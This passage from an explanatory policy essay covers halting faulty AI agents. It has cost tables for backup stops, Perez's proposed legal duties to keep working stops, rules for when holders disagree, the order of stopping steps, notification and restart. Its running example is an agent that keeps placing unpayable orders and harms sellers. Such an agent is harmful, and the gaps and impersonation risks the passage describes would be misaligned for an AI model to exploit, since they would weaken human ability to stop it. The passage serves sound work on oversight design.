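| Principal | 40 minutes | $240,000 | Instructions, stock, budget and full logs | One agent, or one of its permissions | Most of it | Low, though it may let a profitable but harmful agent run |
| Regulator | 2 days | $17.28 million | Reports and complaints | One firm, if the law allows | None | High, since officials may act for political reasons |

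The payment provider limits the manufacturer's payments to $30,000, but the agent can keep ordering goods it can't pay for. If nobody else acts until the principal notices at minute 40, the agent places another 1,050 orders worth $210,000. Some sellers will have shipped, and they and the manufacturer will dispute who should pay. If the marketplace suspends the account at minute 10, only 150 orders, worth $30,000, are in dispute.

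Each of the other stops also harms somebody. The marketplace's suspension blocks supplies that the factory needs, and the clearinghouse's refusal stops the manufacturer's other agents if they share its deposit. A principal that shuts its agent down may cancel orders that sellers have already started to fill. The developer's cutoff and a regulator's withdrawal of the model also stop services unrelated to the fault.

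Each extra holder also adds less protection than the one before. Suppose the principal always notices a fault after 40 minutes, one agent-hour in 10,000 is faulty, and a wrongful halt costs an owner $100. Each backup independently catches 70% of faults and wrongly halts a sound agent in 2% of hours.

| Backup added to the principal | Average spent per fault | Saving per agent-hour | Added cost of wrongful halts per agent-hour |
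|---|---|---|---|
| None | $240,000 | | |
| Payment provider | $93,000 | $14.70 | $2.00 |
| Marketplace as well | $55,200 | $3.78 | $1.96 |
| Developer as well | $47,640 | $0.76 | $1.92 |

On these figures, the payment provider and the marketplace are worth having as backups, but adding the developer costs more than it saves. The developer would still be valuable if its own model had a fault, because it could stop the model for all its customers at once.

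### Perez's two layers

Perez wants the law to make stops possible at several points, because no single party can stop every part of an agent. None of the instruments he surveyed provides for halting a system at several points at once. The EU AI Act divides its stopping powers among four parties and sets the order in which they notify each other, but not the order in which they act. It also doesn't require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped.

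He proposes two layers of reform. The aim of the first is to make sure that somebody can stop a dangerous system:

- **A duty to keep a working stop.** This would cover whoever controls the model, the agent's connections to its tools, the servers, the processors or the power supply. These parties would have to use their stops when ordered, so a regulator could have the legal authority while a private firm operated the switch.
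- **Emergency power over infrastructure.** An agency could order computing providers, model hosts and the gateways that carry an agent's requests to interrupt a particular activity, if this was necessary to avert serious and imminent harm.
- **Access to evidence.** Firms that use a high-risk system would get the provider's testing records. If they presented credible evidence of danger, the authority would have to evaluate it and give a reasoned decision within a set period.

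Perez's second layer, an idea borrowed from climate law, is meant to limit the harm when a stop fails. The law would require hospitals, banks and utilities to keep a minimum service running. It would also require a manual stop that anyone present could use on physical equipment controlled by an agent. Some actions would take effect only after a delay, and essential records would be stored where the agent couldn't reach them.

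The delay would help the manufacturer most because it works even if every holder misses the fault at first. Perez would limit delays to actions whose potential harm justifies the wait. For a stream of $200 orders, that harm would have to be judged by their total.

He also wants every party needed to stop an agent to be bound by a plan before the agent is deployed. His example of what happens without such a plan is Conficker, a malicious program that began spreading between computers in November 2008. Antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers worked together to contain it, but one participant said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

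More stopping points also give an attacker more people to impersonate. Perez would therefore require each holder to check who sent a stop command and whether that person was authorized to, using a system that the agent can't influence.

### The case for one responsible holder

The calculation for five holders assumes that each tries as hard as it would alone, but a marketplace that knows the bank is watching may watch less carefully. If each holder missed 75% of faults instead of 30%, 24% of faults would get past all five, which is only slightly better than one diligent holder. At 79% each, the five would do worse than that one holder. The Boston escalator accident was an extreme case, since any passing rider could have pressed the button.

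With one responsible holder, a seller would also know whom to call, and a court would know whom to blame. Perez's survey describes a case without one, a US executive order from June 2026 that gives AI security tasks to five senior officials and names no lead. None of the five was involved when the government forced Anthropic's models offline that month.

One holder can't reach every part of an agent. Perez notes that a single authority would need a channel to each stopping point, and would have to put the stops in the right order and check that each had worked. It would also be a single target for hackers, lobbyists and governments.

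Giving one holder the duty to act and keeping the others as backups would preserve most of both advantages. The responsible holder would monitor the agent continuously and be accountable for any fault it missed. The backups would need only a working kill switch and someone to receive warnings. This would also partly answer the industry's objection that Regulation AT's three levels of control would make firms pay for the same check several times.

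### Who prevails when holders disagree

Suppose the payment provider blocks the agent's charges and the principal then says a storm is coming and the orders are real. If the provider acted only to protect the principal's money, it should lift the block once it has confirmed that the message came from the principal. It should be able to keep the block if it would bear the loss itself or if the agent is harming other people. In either case it should control only its own service, and the marketplace should make its own decision.

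If instead the principal wants to stop and a marketplace wants trading to continue, the principal's decision should apply to all new orders. Sellers would keep their rights under deals already made.

Government orders can conflict too. A US agency might order a bank to cut off an agent while another investigates the bank for refusing lawful customers. The order to cut off the agent should normally prevail until it expires, because a court can compensate a firm for a few lost days more easily than it can recover money from thousands of sellers. There should be an exception when stopping an agent could injure people, such as when it orders a hospital's medicines.

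Holders that agree to stop an agent can still get in each other's way. If the developer cuts off the model while the agent is cancelling its mistaken orders, the cancellations stop as well. If the principal wipes the server, the others lose the logs. For the faulty agent, a sensible order would be:

1. The marketplace refuses new orders.
2. The payment provider holds any payments that are still pending.
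3. The principal withdraws the agent's credentials, including those of its helpers.
4. The principal saves the logs and closes the program.

No holder should wait for the one before it if that holder doesn't respond.

### Who must be told, and who may restart the agent

Whoever stops an agent should immediately tell the agent's principal, any other holders they know of, and the sellers with open orders. Reid and colleagues recommend that firms in a shared market agree in advance on a joint response to data leaks, and the same plan could cover faulty agents. They also want each firm to sign the record of its own agents' actions, so that investigators can combine the records and detect changes to them.

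NIST, NSA and CISA advise organizations to set up a channel through which outsiders can report incidents. Sellers would need one to warn a manufacturer whose agent was flooding them with orders, because the agent's operator can take far too long to get in touch. In TechRadar, Mitiga's chief operating officer counted roughly 30 incidents that four AI companies had disclosed between July and October 2026, about half of which reached an outside party. Google took roughly four months to confirm a May breach that involved its Gemini model.

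Perez found no law that specifies who may put a stopped system back into service or what evidence they need. The US guide recommends that organizations resume training, testing or deployment only if senior leadership is satisfied with the risk, according to The Vanguard USA. That works inside one company, but the manufacturer's managers can't lift the bank's block.

Each holder should therefore lift only its own halt, after the principal has asked for a restart and shown that it has fixed the fault. The agent would return to full operation once the last holder lifted its halt. Each halt would also need an expiry date or a review, because a holder that never responded could otherwise keep the agent stopped forever.

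The holders also have to lift their halts in the right order. If the payment provider unblocks the agent first, the agent's program may retry the charges for all 150 unpaid orders and spend $30,000 within seconds. Somebody has to cancel those orders before payments resume. Tomašev and colleagues add that reliably stopping an agent requires tracking every task it has handed to other agents. A record of those tasks would also let the manufacturer check that none of the agent's helpers is still waiting to send an order.
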